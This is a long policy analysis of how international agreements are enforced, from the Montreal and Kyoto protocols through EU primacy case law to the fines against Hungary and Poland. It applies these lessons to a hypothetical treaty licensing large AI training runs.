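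Some historical evidence supports the argument that agreements need stronger enforcement when they demand more of governments. SALT II, an arms agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, needed little enforcement because it still allowed total nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent, roughly as both sides had planned. As trade rules and European integration became more demanding over several decades, governments strengthened enforcement. They made it almost impossible to block penalties at the World Trade Organization and gave the European Court of Justice more power to punish violations.

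Governments that already intended to cooperate closely may have objected less to enforcement, so cooperation and enforcement could increase together without one depending on the other. A government that once accepted strong enforcement can also come to find it too strong, as the United States did when it disabled the WTO's appeals system.

Some deep arms treaties, including the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, had no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues suspect that these treaties were less deep than they looked, because their depth is measured against how the Soviet system would have behaved without them, and that system was about to disappear. This argument is more persuasive for the treaties of the early 1990s than for the 1987 treaty, which was signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

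Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, treaties limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit or more. A 1978 agreement instead required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, to keep the water from mixing with oil. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and one day's detention cost its operator about $20,000. Compliance became nearly perfect. The management school emphasises that inspectors could now see whether a ship complied, while Downs and colleagues emphasise detention. Since the two changes came together, nobody can say how much each contributed. The case is still useful for a treaty aimed at private developers, because the penalty fell on the company and a port did not have to wait for the ship's home government to act.

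Downs and colleagues think that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, but that governments do not know how to produce such changes on demand. They also argue that penalties stay low because political leaders expect that they will sometimes want to break the rules themselves, for instance to protect an industry during a recession. Leaders therefore agree on penalties that discourage constant cheating but leave room for occasional cheating. The governments negotiating an AI treaty might do the same if they thought they could one day need a forbidden model for their own defence.

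### What 224 studies found

For a long time the two schools argued mostly from individual cases. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, the first attempt to combine the statistical evidence across all fields. Hoffman describes the work in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Over ten years the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only 82 of them gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. The team analysed 53 treaties.

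Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the pooled results showed no measurable effect in the intended direction. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report the worst results for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with worse human rights practices, more child labour and no improvement in health. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which preceded the WTO, was associated with less child labour.

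Hoffman and colleagues also compared four features of treaty design in the five fields outside trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results, but complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules were not. The team calls enforcement mechanisms the only modifiable design choice with the potential to make such treaties more effective. This looks like strong support for the enforcement school, since much of what the management school recommends is openness and oversight.

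Trade and finance treaties, however, worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. The enforcement school replies that states can punish each other without one. Downs and colleagues note that between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, without waiting for that body's approval. A country that raises its tariffs can expect others to raise theirs. Exporters also have their own reasons to press governments to keep markets open.

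The finding on enforcement is weaker than its prominence suggests. The studies compare states that joined a treaty with states that did not, or the same state before and after joining. Because states choose whether to join, these comparisons can overstate or understate a treaty's effect. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties to win diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they violate them. If their conduct then gets worse, the treaty may not be the cause. Almost every country has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which leaves very few non-members for comparison.

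States also choose whether to accept enforcement. A government that already means to comply has less to fear from penalties, so treaties with penalties may attract the states most likely to comply anyway. Few treaties outside trade have strong penalties, and those that do may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having fewer members.

The definition of enforcement also matters. The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed legal penalties, fines, and "naming and shaming" as examples. When the results came out, Poirier described enforcement as a specific sanction or consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority could deliver. Public criticism alone would not normally meet that description. Both definitions put treaties with mild and severe penalties in the same group, so the result is little help in judging how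 severe a penalty needs to be.

A further doubt concerns the statistical method, because the team compared outcomes as different as trade flows and infant health by converting them to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is usually an estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty, so it gets larger when researchers have more data, even if the effect stays the same. Trade economists have unusually rich data, which could make trade treaties look more effective by comparison. A treaty may also have had an effect even where the result is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Poirier and Hoffman concede that many of these treaties have either failed or lacked rigorous study, though their paper's title makes a stronger claim.

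Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also tended to do better, possibly because large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it. Effects were largest when researchers measured them from signing and much smaller when they measured from ratification, and there was no effect when they measured from entry into force. Hoffman and colleagues infer that the attention and contact that come with negotiations change behaviour more than the legal obligation does. Downs and colleagues would probably object that a government may sign when it was about to change its policy anyway. The timing result also fits poorly with the finding on enforcement, because a treaty's penalties cannot normally apply until the treaty is in force.

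*Enforcing International Labor Law with Trade Incentives* (2025) examines how countries respond when the United States uses trade penalties to enforce workers' rights. Some US trade benefits depend on respect for those rights, and the government can open a case against a country that violates them. The study found that a country's political alliance with the United States, judged by how similarly the two voted in the UN General Assembly, predicted improvement better than its reliance on the benefits. Many scholars had assumed that heavy reliance made these cases most effective. The study concludes that the cases work more through reputation and strategic interaction than through outright coercion.

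That result does not fit a simple comparison of gains with penalties. If an ally also risks losing something beyond the trade benefits, such as military support or goodwill in Washington, the comparison still holds, but the visible penalty is only part of the total. Either way, the finding is discouraging for AI, because American pressure would most need to influence China, which is not a US ally.

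### Kyoto and Montreal

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited greenhouse gas emissions and had a penalty for missing a target. The 1987 Montreal Protocol combined restrictions on trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with money for poorer countries. Montreal worked far better, though its penalties were only one of several differences between the treaties.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, most industrial countries accepted a limit on their average emissions from 2008 to 2012. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 percent. It also lost the right to sell emission permits and had to submit a plan for returning to compliance. The penalty was therefore mostly a promise to cut more later, which the violator would have to carry out itself under a new target that it helped negotiate. It could avoid the penalty by refusing a new target or leaving the treaty.

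Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 percent above it. The government estimated that buying enough foreign permits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. In December 2011 it gave the required year's notice of withdrawal, and it left the treaty in December 2012, before anyone could apply the penalty for missing the target. Other countries criticised the decision but did not restrict Canadian trade. Canada therefore avoided a cost of about C$14 billion and faced an expected penalty close to zero.

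The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol with targets for the first period all complied, though nine did so only by using permits or credits from elsewhere. Their compliance is weak evidence of the treaty's effect, because economic collapse had already cut emissions in the former communist countries far below their limits, the United States had never ratified, and China and other developing countries had no limits.

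Under the Montreal Protocol, parties stopped buying the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty and later stopped selling to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Unlike the power to suspend the trading rights of a party that breaks the treaty, these restrictions penalise countries for staying out, so a government cannot escape them by withdrawing. The Kyoto Protocol had no similar restrictions.

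The Montreal Protocol also paid poorer countries to take part and gave them about ten more years to meet the limits. Chayes and Chayes describe it as the first treaty whose parties committed to giving developing countries significant help with the extra costs of compliance. The parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for this, and China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member eventually joined, and the parties have phased out nearly all of the ozone-depleting chemicals.

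It is hard to say how much the trade restrictions contributed, because every country joined and might have done so without the threat of penalties. Cutting CFCs was also much cheaper than cutting greenhouse gases. Substitutes for CFCs were available for most uses at a moderate price, and a small number of companies made most of the world's supply. The largest, the American firm DuPont, came out in favour of international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the replacements. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles, farms and most of industry, and in the 1990s there was no comparably cheap way to replace fossil fuels.

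American interests also differed between ozone and climate. The US government estimated that cutting CFCs would prevent enough skin cancers to be worthwhile for the United States even if other countries did little, and it helped lead the Montreal negotiations. On climate, the Senate voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any agreement that exempted developing countries from limits or would seriously harm the American economy.

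Downs and colleagues go further and treat Montreal as a shallow treaty. They cite 1994 research concluding that it largely recorded cuts polluters were already prepared to make, and note that most of the reductions came before ratification. This may be fair for the rich countries and the original target, a 50 percent cut by about 2000, but it is less convincing for what followed. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and they later extended the controls to more chemicals and to developing countries whose use had been growing. Chayes and Chayes see this as the normal course of a successful treaty, which starts with modest duties and adds to them as experience and scientific knowledge grow.

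Russia's breach of the Montreal Protocol in the 1990s shows help and pressure working together. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. They restricted its exports of the chemicals and tied financial aid to progress, and international donors paid to close the factories. Production stopped in 2000. Russia lacked the means to comply, as the management school would expect, but it also faced conditions on the aid and the loss of export sales.

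A treaty on advanced AI would share one of the Montreal Protocol's advantages, because a few companies in a few countries train the largest models. But the sacrifice it required of them would be closer to the Kyoto Protocol's. DuPont could replace CFCs with another product, but a developer that cancels a large training run has no obvious substitute to sell, and may expect a rival to train the model instead.

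## Direct effect and primacy: EU law in national courts

The penalties in the Kyoto and Montreal protocols worked only if governments chose to apply them. In the EU, a company can enforce many of a member state's obligations by suing the state in its own courts. Six countries signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957 to create the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. The treaty did not clearly provide for such suits, but the Court of Justice developed the system in a series of judgments that began in 1963.

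### Van Gend en Loos and direct effect

In September 1960 Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport company, imported the chemical urea-formaldehyde from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged a duty of 8 percent. Article 12 of the Treaty of Rome forbade member states from raising customs duties on trade with one another, and the company objected that the duty had been 3 percent when the treaty came into force. A new tariff schedule had since moved the product to a more heavily taxed category. The Dutch tribunal for customs cases asked the Court of Justice whether a company could rely on Article 12 before a national court.

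The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963) records that three of the six member governments argued against the company. Belgium thought the question belonged to Dutch constitutional law. The Netherlands pointed out that the treaty already let the Commission or another member state sue over breaches, and warned that a second route might make states less willing to cooperate. Germany argued that Article 12 bound states only towards one another, so a German customs duty that violated it would still be valid in German law. The Court's advocate general, who gives the judges an independent opinion before they decide, also thought that Article 12 imposed an obligation only on states.

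The judges disagreed. They reasoned that a common market directly affects the people who trade in it, and that the treaty's preamble referred to peoples as well as governments. National courts could also ask the Court of Justice to interpret the treaty, which implied that people could rely on it in those courts. The judges concluded that the Community was "a new legal order of international law" whose subjects included individuals. Article 12 was also suitable for a court to apply. It was clear and unconditional, and because it was only a prohibition on states, no parliament had to legislate first, so it therefore had direct effect.

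The judges also argued that a lawsuit by the Commission might come too late to help an importer, and that companies protecting their own interests would provide extra supervision of governments. In this case the Commission would probably never have sued. It supported the company on direct effect but believed that the duty had not increased, because officials had previously treated the product as glue and charged 10 percent. The Court left that question of fact to the Dutch tribunal.

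### Costa v ENEL and primacy

Direct effect would have little force if a parliament could override it by passing a new law. In 1962 Italy nationalised its electricity industry and transferred the companies' assets to a new body, ENEL. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer who owned shares in one of the companies, refused to pay his ENEL bill. *How European Law Became Supreme* gives the amount as 1,925 lire, worth about €22 in 2018.

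*Costa v Enel judgment* (Mańko, 2024) describes the two lawsuits that followed in a Milan small-claims court. In the first, the judge consulted only Italy's Constitutional Court, which held that a later Italian law prevails over the Treaty of Rome. In the second, a different judge sent questions to the Court of Justice as well. The Italian government called this "absolutely inadmissible", arguing that an Italian judge had to apply Italian law whatever the treaty meant.

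The European Court of Justice rejected that argument in *Costa v ENEL* (Case 6/64, 1964). It reasoned that the member states had limited their own sovereignty to create permanent institutions with real powers, and that the treaty had become part of their legal systems. If each state could override the treaty with a later law, the same rule would apply in some countries and not in others. The treaty specified when states could act alone and made them seek permission for other exceptions, which would be pointless if they could simply legislate. It also made regulations binding and directly applicable in every member state. The court concluded that no national law, however framed, could override Community law.

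Much of this reasoning concerns what would go wrong without primacy, because no treaty article expressly established it. A critic could reply that every treaty is applied less evenly when its parties legislate against it. Ordinary international law allows for this, holding the state responsible for the breach but leaving the statute in force at home.

Of the provisions Costa relied on, the Court found that only those on setting up businesses and on commercial monopolies gave him rights, and it left the Milan judge to apply them. Another provision required states to consult the Commission before passing laws that might distort competition. The Court held that this bound Italy but gave individuals no rights they could enforce. A rule requiring governments to notify one another of large AI training runs would probably also bind states without giving individuals enforceable rights, even within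 the EU.

In 1970 the Court held that Community law prevails even over national constitutions. In 1978 it held that every national judge must disregard a conflicting national law without waiting for parliament or a constitutional court to remove it. Primacy applies to acts of both parliaments and governments, down to ministerial circulars, according to EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law*.

### The ban on retaliation

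Under decrees of November 1958, Belgium and Luxembourg introduced duties on milk powder, condensed milk and some cheeses from other member states. The Commission's case against them developed slowly, as Roemer (1964) recounts in *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Roemer*. The Commission wrote to the two governments in November 1961, issued a formal opinion in April 1963 and sued that October, while they continued to collect the duties.

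Luxembourg and Belgium defended themselves partly by arguing that the Community had broken its own commitments. The Council, in which the member governments make joint decisions, had resolved to organise a common milk market by 1962 but missed the deadline. The two states argued that the common system would have replaced their import duties if the Council had acted on time. Horsley (2021) explains in *Rethinking Judicial Narratives* that they claimed a right under general international law to respond unilaterally to a breach of the treaty. The Court rejected this claim in *Commission v Luxembourg and Belgium* in November 1964, holding that a state could not justify breaking its obligations by pointing to someone else's failure unless the treaty expressly allowed it.

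Later cases applied the rule to breaches by other member states. In the early 1990s Britain refused to license exports of live sheep to Spain because it believed Spanish slaughterhouses were ignoring an EU directive on stunning animals. An exporter, Hedley Lomas, sued, and in 1996 the Court held that Britain could not use its own trade restrictions to correct a Spanish breach and could owe the exporter damages. Member states therefore generally cannot use the countermeasures permitted by international law against each other in matters EU law governs.

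The political scientist William Phelan, in *The European Legal Order*, argues that this ban on retaliation is linked to direct effect and primacy. States could give up retaliation because their partners' courts would enforce the rules instead. Businesses benefited too, since retaliation often harms firms with no part in the dispute. In one World Trade Organization dispute, the EU put sanctions on American toilet paper, forklift trucks, fishhooks and jewellery. *Dairy Products, 1964* (2019), a chapter of Phelan's later book, cites the writings of Robert Lecourt, a judge on the Court at the time, in support of the link.

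Horsley objects, and Phelan concedes, that this explanation appears nowhere in the text of *Van Gend en Loos*. It therefore better explains why the system suited governments than what the judges intended in 1963. It still matters for AI, because a government would take a large risk if it gave up the right to respond to a rival's unlicensed training run without being confident that the rival's courts would stop the run.

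After losing the milk duties case in Luxembourg, the Belgian state passed a law in 1968 to avoid refunding the money it had collected, and an importer sued in Belgium. In *Minister for Economic Affairs v. SA Fromagerie Franco-Suisse "Le Ski"* (1971), Belgium's Court of Cassation held that the Treaty of Rome prevailed over the later law. The Commission's case had established that the duties were illegal, but dealing with the refund required a private claim in a national court.

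### Francovich and damages

Some EU rules cannot have direct effect because they leave essential details to the member states. A 1980 directive required each state to guarantee workers some of their unpaid wages if their employer became insolvent. Governments had until October 1983 to set up a scheme, but Italy failed to do so. Andrea Francovich, who worked for an electronics company in Vicenza, received only occasional payments towards his wages. He won a judgment for about 6 million lire, but whenever the bailiff called, the company's premises were closed. In a second case, a bankrupt employer owed Danila Bonifaci and 33 colleagues more than 253 million lire. The workers sued the Italian state.

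In *Francovich* (1991), the European Court of Justice held that workers with insolvent employers could not directly claim the unpaid wages guaranteed by a directive that Italy had failed to implement. The directive specified who should be paid and the minimum amount, but it let each state decide which institution would pay. The Court held that Italy could still owe the workers damages for failing to implement the directive, because otherwise a state could deprive people of their EU rights by doing nothing.

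The Court set three conditions for such a claim. The directive must be meant to give rights to individuals, the content of those rights must be identifiable from its text, and the state's failure must have caused the loss. National law governs the details, but it may not make compensation practically impossible to obtain. In 1996 the Court added that where a state has real discretion, its breach must also be sufficiently serious. Failing to implement a directive at all meets that test.

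Francovich never benefited, because the Court ruled in 1995 that the directive covered only workers whose employers could go through formal insolvency proceedings, and his employer could not.

State liability would also be of limited help with the hypothetical licensing rule. If the rule were a directive and a member state ignored it, developers there would have no duty to get a licence, because a directive does not by itself impose obligations on private parties. Someone who feared an unlicensed model could claim damages only if the rule gave them a personal right and the state's inaction had caused them a loss. A risk to the public at large would probably not meet those conditions.

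### One claim from start to finish

Suppose the licensing rule is an EU regulation under which a licence from one member state is valid in all of them, and no state may demand "further authorisation". An invented developer, Kestrel, holds an Estonian licence and rents a data centre in Portugal. Portugal's parliament then passes a law requiring developers with foreign licences to pay €2 million before each large training run.

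Kestrel pays under protest and asks for a refund. The Portuguese authority refuses because the new law requires the charge. Kestrel then sues in a Portuguese administrative court. It does not need help from the Estonian government, and it can rely on the regulation even though Portugal never passed a law to implement it.

The judge is unsure whether a charge counts as "further authorisation". She may decide this herself or send the Court of Justice a preliminary reference, which is a question about EU law that a national court asks before deciding its case. If hers were a court of last resort, she would have to refer the question unless the answer was obvious or the Court had already given it. She would also have to ask the Court of Justice whether the regulation is valid if she thought it was not, because only the EU's courts can invalidate EU law.

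She suspends the case and asks whether the regulation forbids a national charge that a developer must pay before it begins training. Kestrel, the Portuguese authority, the Commission and all 27 governments may submit their views. References typically take about a year and a half.

The Court of Justice answers that such a charge is a further authorisation. Its task is to interpret EU law, so it does not strike down the Portuguese law or order a refund. The Portuguese judge checks that Kestrel had to pay before it could start. She then disregards the national law and orders the authority to return the €2 million with interest. The law may stay on the statute book for a while, but other developers can use the same interpretation in any court in the EU.

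### Private claimants and national judges

Under an ordinary treaty, Kestrel would have to persuade Estonia to take up its complaint, and Estonia might prefer to keep on good terms with Portugal. Under EU law, the injured company finds the breach, gathers the evidence and pays the initial costs of the case, and the Commission does not have to know about it.

Governments also find it harder to resist. A government can criticise a foreign court with little trouble at home, but in Kestrel's case it would have to ignore a Portuguese judgment. Nollkaemper (2012), in *The role of national courts in inducing compliance*, argues that governments can no longer ignore EU law without confronting their own courts, which states governed by the rule of law cannot do systematically. The legal scholar Joseph Weiler called the result an "all-or-nothing effect", where a state must either leave or basically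 comply.

Enforcement through national courts depends on independent judges. Nollkaemper notes that national courts are part of the state whose obligations they are supposed to enforce. Judges may share their government's view of the national interest or depend on the government for their careers, and many believe the state should speak with one voice in foreign affairs.

Private enforcement also depends on someone having a reason to sue. Kestrel wanted its money back, but a developer that avoids a licence has no complaint, and the state that lets it do so may welcome the investment. A competitor that went through the licensing process might sue, if national procedure allowed it. Rules that protect the public from a diffuse risk are therefore less likely to be enforced through direct effect than rules that open a market.

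### When a treaty has no such force: Medellín v Texas

In 1993 José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston, and a Texas court sentenced him to death. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required the police to tell him that he could ask to have the Mexican consulate informed of his arrest, but they did not. Mexico sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over his case and others like it, and in 2004 the International Court ruled that the United States must review the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín.

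President George W. Bush decided that state courts should carry out the ruling. The Texas courts refused, because under Texas law Medellín had raised the issue too late. In *Medellín v Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court agreed with Texas by six votes to three.

Nobody disputed that the International Court's judgment bound the United States internationally, but the justices disagreed over whether an American court had to apply it as domestic law. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that under the UN Charter each member "undertakes to comply" with such judgments, and read this as a promise of future action by the political branches. He concluded that Congress would have to pass a law before the judgment could override Texas procedure, and that a presidential memorandum could not take its place. The three dissenters thought the treaties the United States had ratified already made the judgment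 enforceable. Congress did not pass a law, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

Under *Costa*, a Milan small-claims judge could set aside an act of the Italian parliament to comply with a treaty, whereas the president of the United States could not get a Texas court to set aside a procedural rule for the same purpose. The US Constitution describes treaties as supreme law, but American courts enforce a treaty directly only if it was meant to operate without further legislation, and even then Congress can override it with a later statute. If an AI treaty left unclear whether it needed further legislation, a developer or a state government could contest it in American courts while the federal government was trying to comply.

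European courts can be just as cautious about treaties with non-EU countries. The Court of Justice generally does not let companies rely on World Trade Organization rules to challenge EU measures. In 1999 it explained that the EU's main trading partners do not let their courts enforce those rules, and that the EU would lose room to negotiate if it alone did so. A global AI agreement would not automatically have direct effect in Europe if the EU joined it.

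### When national judges refuse

The main objection to this account is that primacy works only as long as national judges accept it. The Court of Justice cannot overturn their judgments or remove them from office. Governments did not clearly agree to primacy either. The historian Morten Rasmussen argues that direct effect and primacy departed from the design governments negotiated in the 1950s. *Making States Comply* (Tallberg 1999) summarises a long dispute between scholars who think the Court took integration well beyond what governments intended and those who think it acted with their consent and adapted its rulings to suit the larger states.

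National constitutional courts mostly came to accept primacy in practice, but many gave a different reason for it than the Court of Justice did. The Court of Justice holds that EU law prevails by its own authority, while Germany's Federal Constitutional Court holds that it prevails because the German parliament approved the EU treaties, and only within the powers that parliament transferred. The two theories give the same result unless someone claims that an EU institution has exceeded its powers, in which case each court considers itself entitled to make the final decision.

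That happened over a programme of bond purchases that the European Central Bank began in 2015 to raise inflation. A group of Germans complained that the bank had exceeded its powers. The German court sent a preliminary reference, and the Court of Justice upheld the programme in 2018. On 5 May 2020 the German court refused to follow that ruling. It held that the Court of Justice had examined the programme's proportionality so superficially that it had exceeded its own powers, and that its judgment therefore did not bind Germany. The Bundesbank would have to stop buying bonds after three months unless the European Central Bank showed that the programme's economic side effects were proportionate to its aims.

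The Court of Justice replied three days later in a press release, stating that it alone could rule that an EU institution had broken EU law and that its answers bound the courts that asked for them. The European Central Bank released documents explaining its reasoning, the German government and parliament declared themselves satisfied, and the Bundesbank kept buying bonds. In June 2021 the Commission opened infringement proceedings against Germany. It closed them that December, after the government formally recognised primacy and promised to do everything in its power to prevent a repeat. That power is limited, because a German government cannot tell independent judges how to rule.

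The Polish challenge was broader. After 2015 Poland's ruling party, Law and Justice, gained more control over the courts, and the Court of Justice ruled against several of its changes to them. Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki then asked the Constitutional Tribunal to review the EU treaty provisions behind those rulings. On 7 October 2021 the Tribunal held that several of these provisions, as the Court of Justice interpreted them, violated the Polish constitution, partly because they let Polish judges examine whether other judges had been properly appointed.

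The Tribunal's own independence was in doubt. In 2015 parliament had elected three judges to Tribunal seats that the previous parliament had already filled. Earlier in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights had found that a panel including one of the three was not a lawful tribunal. Weiler's theory assumes that a government must defy its own judges to resist EU law, but this government had judges who supported it in doing so.

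On 18 December 2025, in a case the Commission had brought, the Court of Justice held that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had violated the primacy of EU law and the binding force of the Court's judgments. It also held that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court, because of irregularities in the appointment of three of its judges and its president. By then Poland had a new government that wanted to restore good relations with the EU, after earlier disputes over its courts had cost the country heavy fines. The judgment obliges Poland to remedy the violations, but the Court of Justice cannot annul the Tribunal's decisions or appoint new judges.

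Many Polish judges had continued to apply EU law and send preliminary references during the dispute without waiting for that ruling, some at the risk of disciplinary action. Across the EU, national courts now send more than 500 references a year, and they rarely refuse openly to follow the Court of Justice's answers.

The disagreement over final authority was still unresolved as 2026 began. A proposed EU constitution would have put primacy into the treaties, but French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005. The Lisbon Treaty, which replaced it, covers primacy only in an attached declaration recalling the Court's case law. In September 2025 Slovakia amended its constitution to claim precedence over EU law in matters of "national identity", including family and cultural questions. The Commission opened proceedings against Slovakia that November.

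## Commission proceedings, fines and withheld funds

The Commission's case against Slovakia began with a letter, as these cases normally do. If Slovakia does not comply, the Court of Justice could eventually fine it for each day of delay. The EU can also withhold money from a member state and, in theory, suspend its voting rights. Since 2017 it has used or started to use each of these powers against Hungary, Poland or both.

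### From a letter to a judgment

Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two main treaties, governs the first stage. The Commission sends the government a letter of formal notice describing the suspected breach, and the government usually has two months to reply. Italy received such a letter in April 2026 for failing to write an EU directive on drinking water correctly into its own law, according to EUbusiness. The Commission can issue a reasoned opinion if the reply does not satisfy it. The opinion explains why the Commission thinks the state has broken EU law and sets a deadline to comply. If the state misses the deadline, the Commission may take it to the Court of Justice. The Commission can also drop the matter at any point, and nobody can compel it to sue.

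Governments settle most of these disputes before they reach the Court. The Commission opened 552 proceedings in 2025 and referred 71 cases to the Court (Eunews, 2026).

If the Commission wins, the Court declares that the state has broken EU law. The state must then comply, but it usually owes no fine at this stage. If it does not comply, the Commission can bring a second case under Article 260 and ask for a fine. The fine can be a lump sum for the past breach, a penalty payment that recurs until the breach ends, or both. Governments gave the Court this power in the Maastricht Treaty, which took effect in 1993. The Court first used it in July 2000, when it ordered Greece to pay €20,000 a day over a waste dump in Crete.

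If a state has failed to report any law carrying out a directive, the Commission can ask for a fine the first time it takes the state to Court, without bringing a second case.

Hungary's asylum case shows how slow the full procedure can be. The Commission sent its first letter in December 2015, after Hungary had built a fence along its border with Serbia and tightened its asylum law. It issued a reasoned opinion two years later and sued in December 2018. In December 2020 the Court ruled that Hungary had unlawfully restricted access to asylum, detained applicants in "transit zones" at the border and removed migrants without proper safeguards. By then Hungary had closed the zones but had begun requiring most asylum seekers to declare their intention at a Hungarian embassy abroad before applying. The Commission sued again in February 2022, and the Court imposed a fine in June 2024, eight and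 a half years after the first letter.

If a member state ignored an EU licensing rule for large training runs, proceedings at this pace would end long after a company had trained its model and probably replaced it.

### How the Commission calculates a daily penalty

When the Commission asks for a penalty payment, it proposes an amount based on a published formula:

Daily penalty = flat rate × seriousness × duration × size of the state

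The European Commission (2026) raised the flat rate to €3,560 a day in March 2026. The seriousness coefficient runs from 1 to 20 and depends on the importance of the rule and the effects of the breach. The duration coefficient runs from 1 to 3 and grows by 0.1 for each month since the first judgment. The size factor compares the state's gross domestic product with the average for member states, so that a fine is a similar burden for large and small countries. The European Commission (2025) removed population from this factor after the Court objected in a case about Poland's failure to protect whistleblowers.

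Suppose a member state with an economy of average size refuses to enforce the licensing rule. The Court rules against it, and 20 months later the Commission brings a second case. The duration coefficient is then 2 and the size factor is 1. If the Commission rates the seriousness at 10, the calculation is:

€3,560 × 10 × 2 × 1 = €71,200 a day

That comes to about €26 million a year. Even with both coefficients at their maximum, the state would pay about €78 million a year, which might not deter a government hoping to attract a data centre worth billions.

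The Court can impose more or less than the Commission proposes, except when a state has failed to report the laws that implement a directive, where it cannot exceed the Commission's figure. In the Hungarian asylum case, the Commission asked for about €16,400 a day and the Court imposed €1 million a day, roughly sixty times as much. The Commission's formula could not have produced that amount, because Hungary's economy is about a third of the average size and even the highest coefficients would give less than €100,000 a day at current rates.

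### Hungary's asylum fine

On 13 June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay a lump sum of €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day it failed to comply. The judges considered the breach exceptionally serious because Hungary was deliberately avoiding a common policy and leaving other member states to deal with the asylum seekers it turned away.

Viktor Orbán, then prime minister, kept the policy. That September, his government missed a deadline to explain how it would comply (Telex, *Hungary misses deadline for aligning asylum law with EU legislation*, 2024). It also did not pay the lump sum.

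Péter Magyar, whose Tisza party defeated Orbán in April 2026, promised to resolve the matter quickly. But in July he called the fine "unacceptable" and asked for the money back, according to *Hungary's Magyar demands migration fine refund from EU* (Zsiros, 2026). He argued that almost every member state now wanted tougher measures against illegal migration, so it was unfair to fine Hungary for doing what others were doing. He expected to get the refund because the EU's next seven-year budget needs the consent of all 27 governments, including his own.

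In September Magyar's government extended a "state of crisis" that Hungary first declared in 2016. It lets the authorities send people back across the border fence without examining their cases individually. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary extends abusive migration state of emergency* (2026) argues that the conditions that could justify an emergency do not exist. Magyar said he needed the extra four months to negotiate with the EU on a replacement that would keep strict border controls.

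By early December the two sides had still not announced a deal, and the total fine, at €1 million a day plus the lump sum, had passed €1.1 billion. Márton Hajdu, a Tisza member of parliament, said on 2 December that he hoped for a deal soon, while the Commission still insisted on full compliance with the Court's rulings, according to Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026). The state of crisis and the embassy requirement both expire at the end of the year, and Kommersant's *Венгрия приближается к отмене миграционного штрафа ЕС* (2026) reports that Hungary's 2027 budget plan contains no money for the fine.

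### Poland's daily fines

The Court can act much faster through interim orders, which require a state to stop doing something while a case is pending. The treaties do not expressly mention fines for ignoring such an order, but the Court held in 2017 that it could impose them, in a case about logging in Poland's Białowieża forest.

The Court used this power twice against Poland in the autumn of 2021. One case concerned Turów, an open-pit coal mine near the Czech and German borders. Czech villagers feared that the mine was draining their groundwater, and in February 2021 the Czech government itself sued Poland, as the TFEU allows. In May the Court ordered Poland to stop mining until it had decided the case. Poland refused, saying that the mine fed a power station it could not do without. On 20 September the Court fined Poland €500,000 a day.

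The two governments settled in February 2022. Poland agreed to pay €45 million and to limit the mine's effects across the border, and the Czech Republic withdrew its case. The fine, which had reached about €68.5 million, may have made Poland keener to settle, but the mine never closed.

The other case concerned the Disciplinary Chamber, a section of Poland's Supreme Court that could punish judges. The Commission argued that the chamber was not independent and that Poland was using discipline to control judges' decisions. In July 2021 the Court ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's work. Poland did not fully obey, and little more than three months after the order the Court fined it €1 million a day.

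In July 2022 Poland replaced the chamber with a new one. The Court found that this improved the situation, but not enough, and halved the fine in April 2023. That June it ruled that Poland's disciplinary system had broken EU law, which ended the fine, because interim orders expire when the Court decides the case. The Commission would have had to start a second case, under Article 260, to have Poland fined again. Poland's fines in this dispute totalled more than €550 million.

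### Deducting unpaid fines

Poland did not pay these fines voluntarily, but the Commission collected them. When a state ignores a demand for payment, EU financial rules let the Commission subtract the debt, with interest, from money the EU owes that state. Every member state receives some EU money, such as farm subsidies, so the Commission can nearly always find a payment to reduce. After Hungary's second payment deadline passed in September 2024, the Commission announced that it would deduct the €200 million Hungary owed in the same way. Nicaragua had no such way to collect its compensation from the United States.

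Poland challenged the deductions before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. In the Turów case, it argued that the settlement had removed the reason for the fine. The General Court rejected this in May 2024, holding that the settlement stopped the fine from growing but did not cancel the amount already due. Otherwise a state could ignore an interim order for months and then erase the debt by settling. Poland appealed the ruling.

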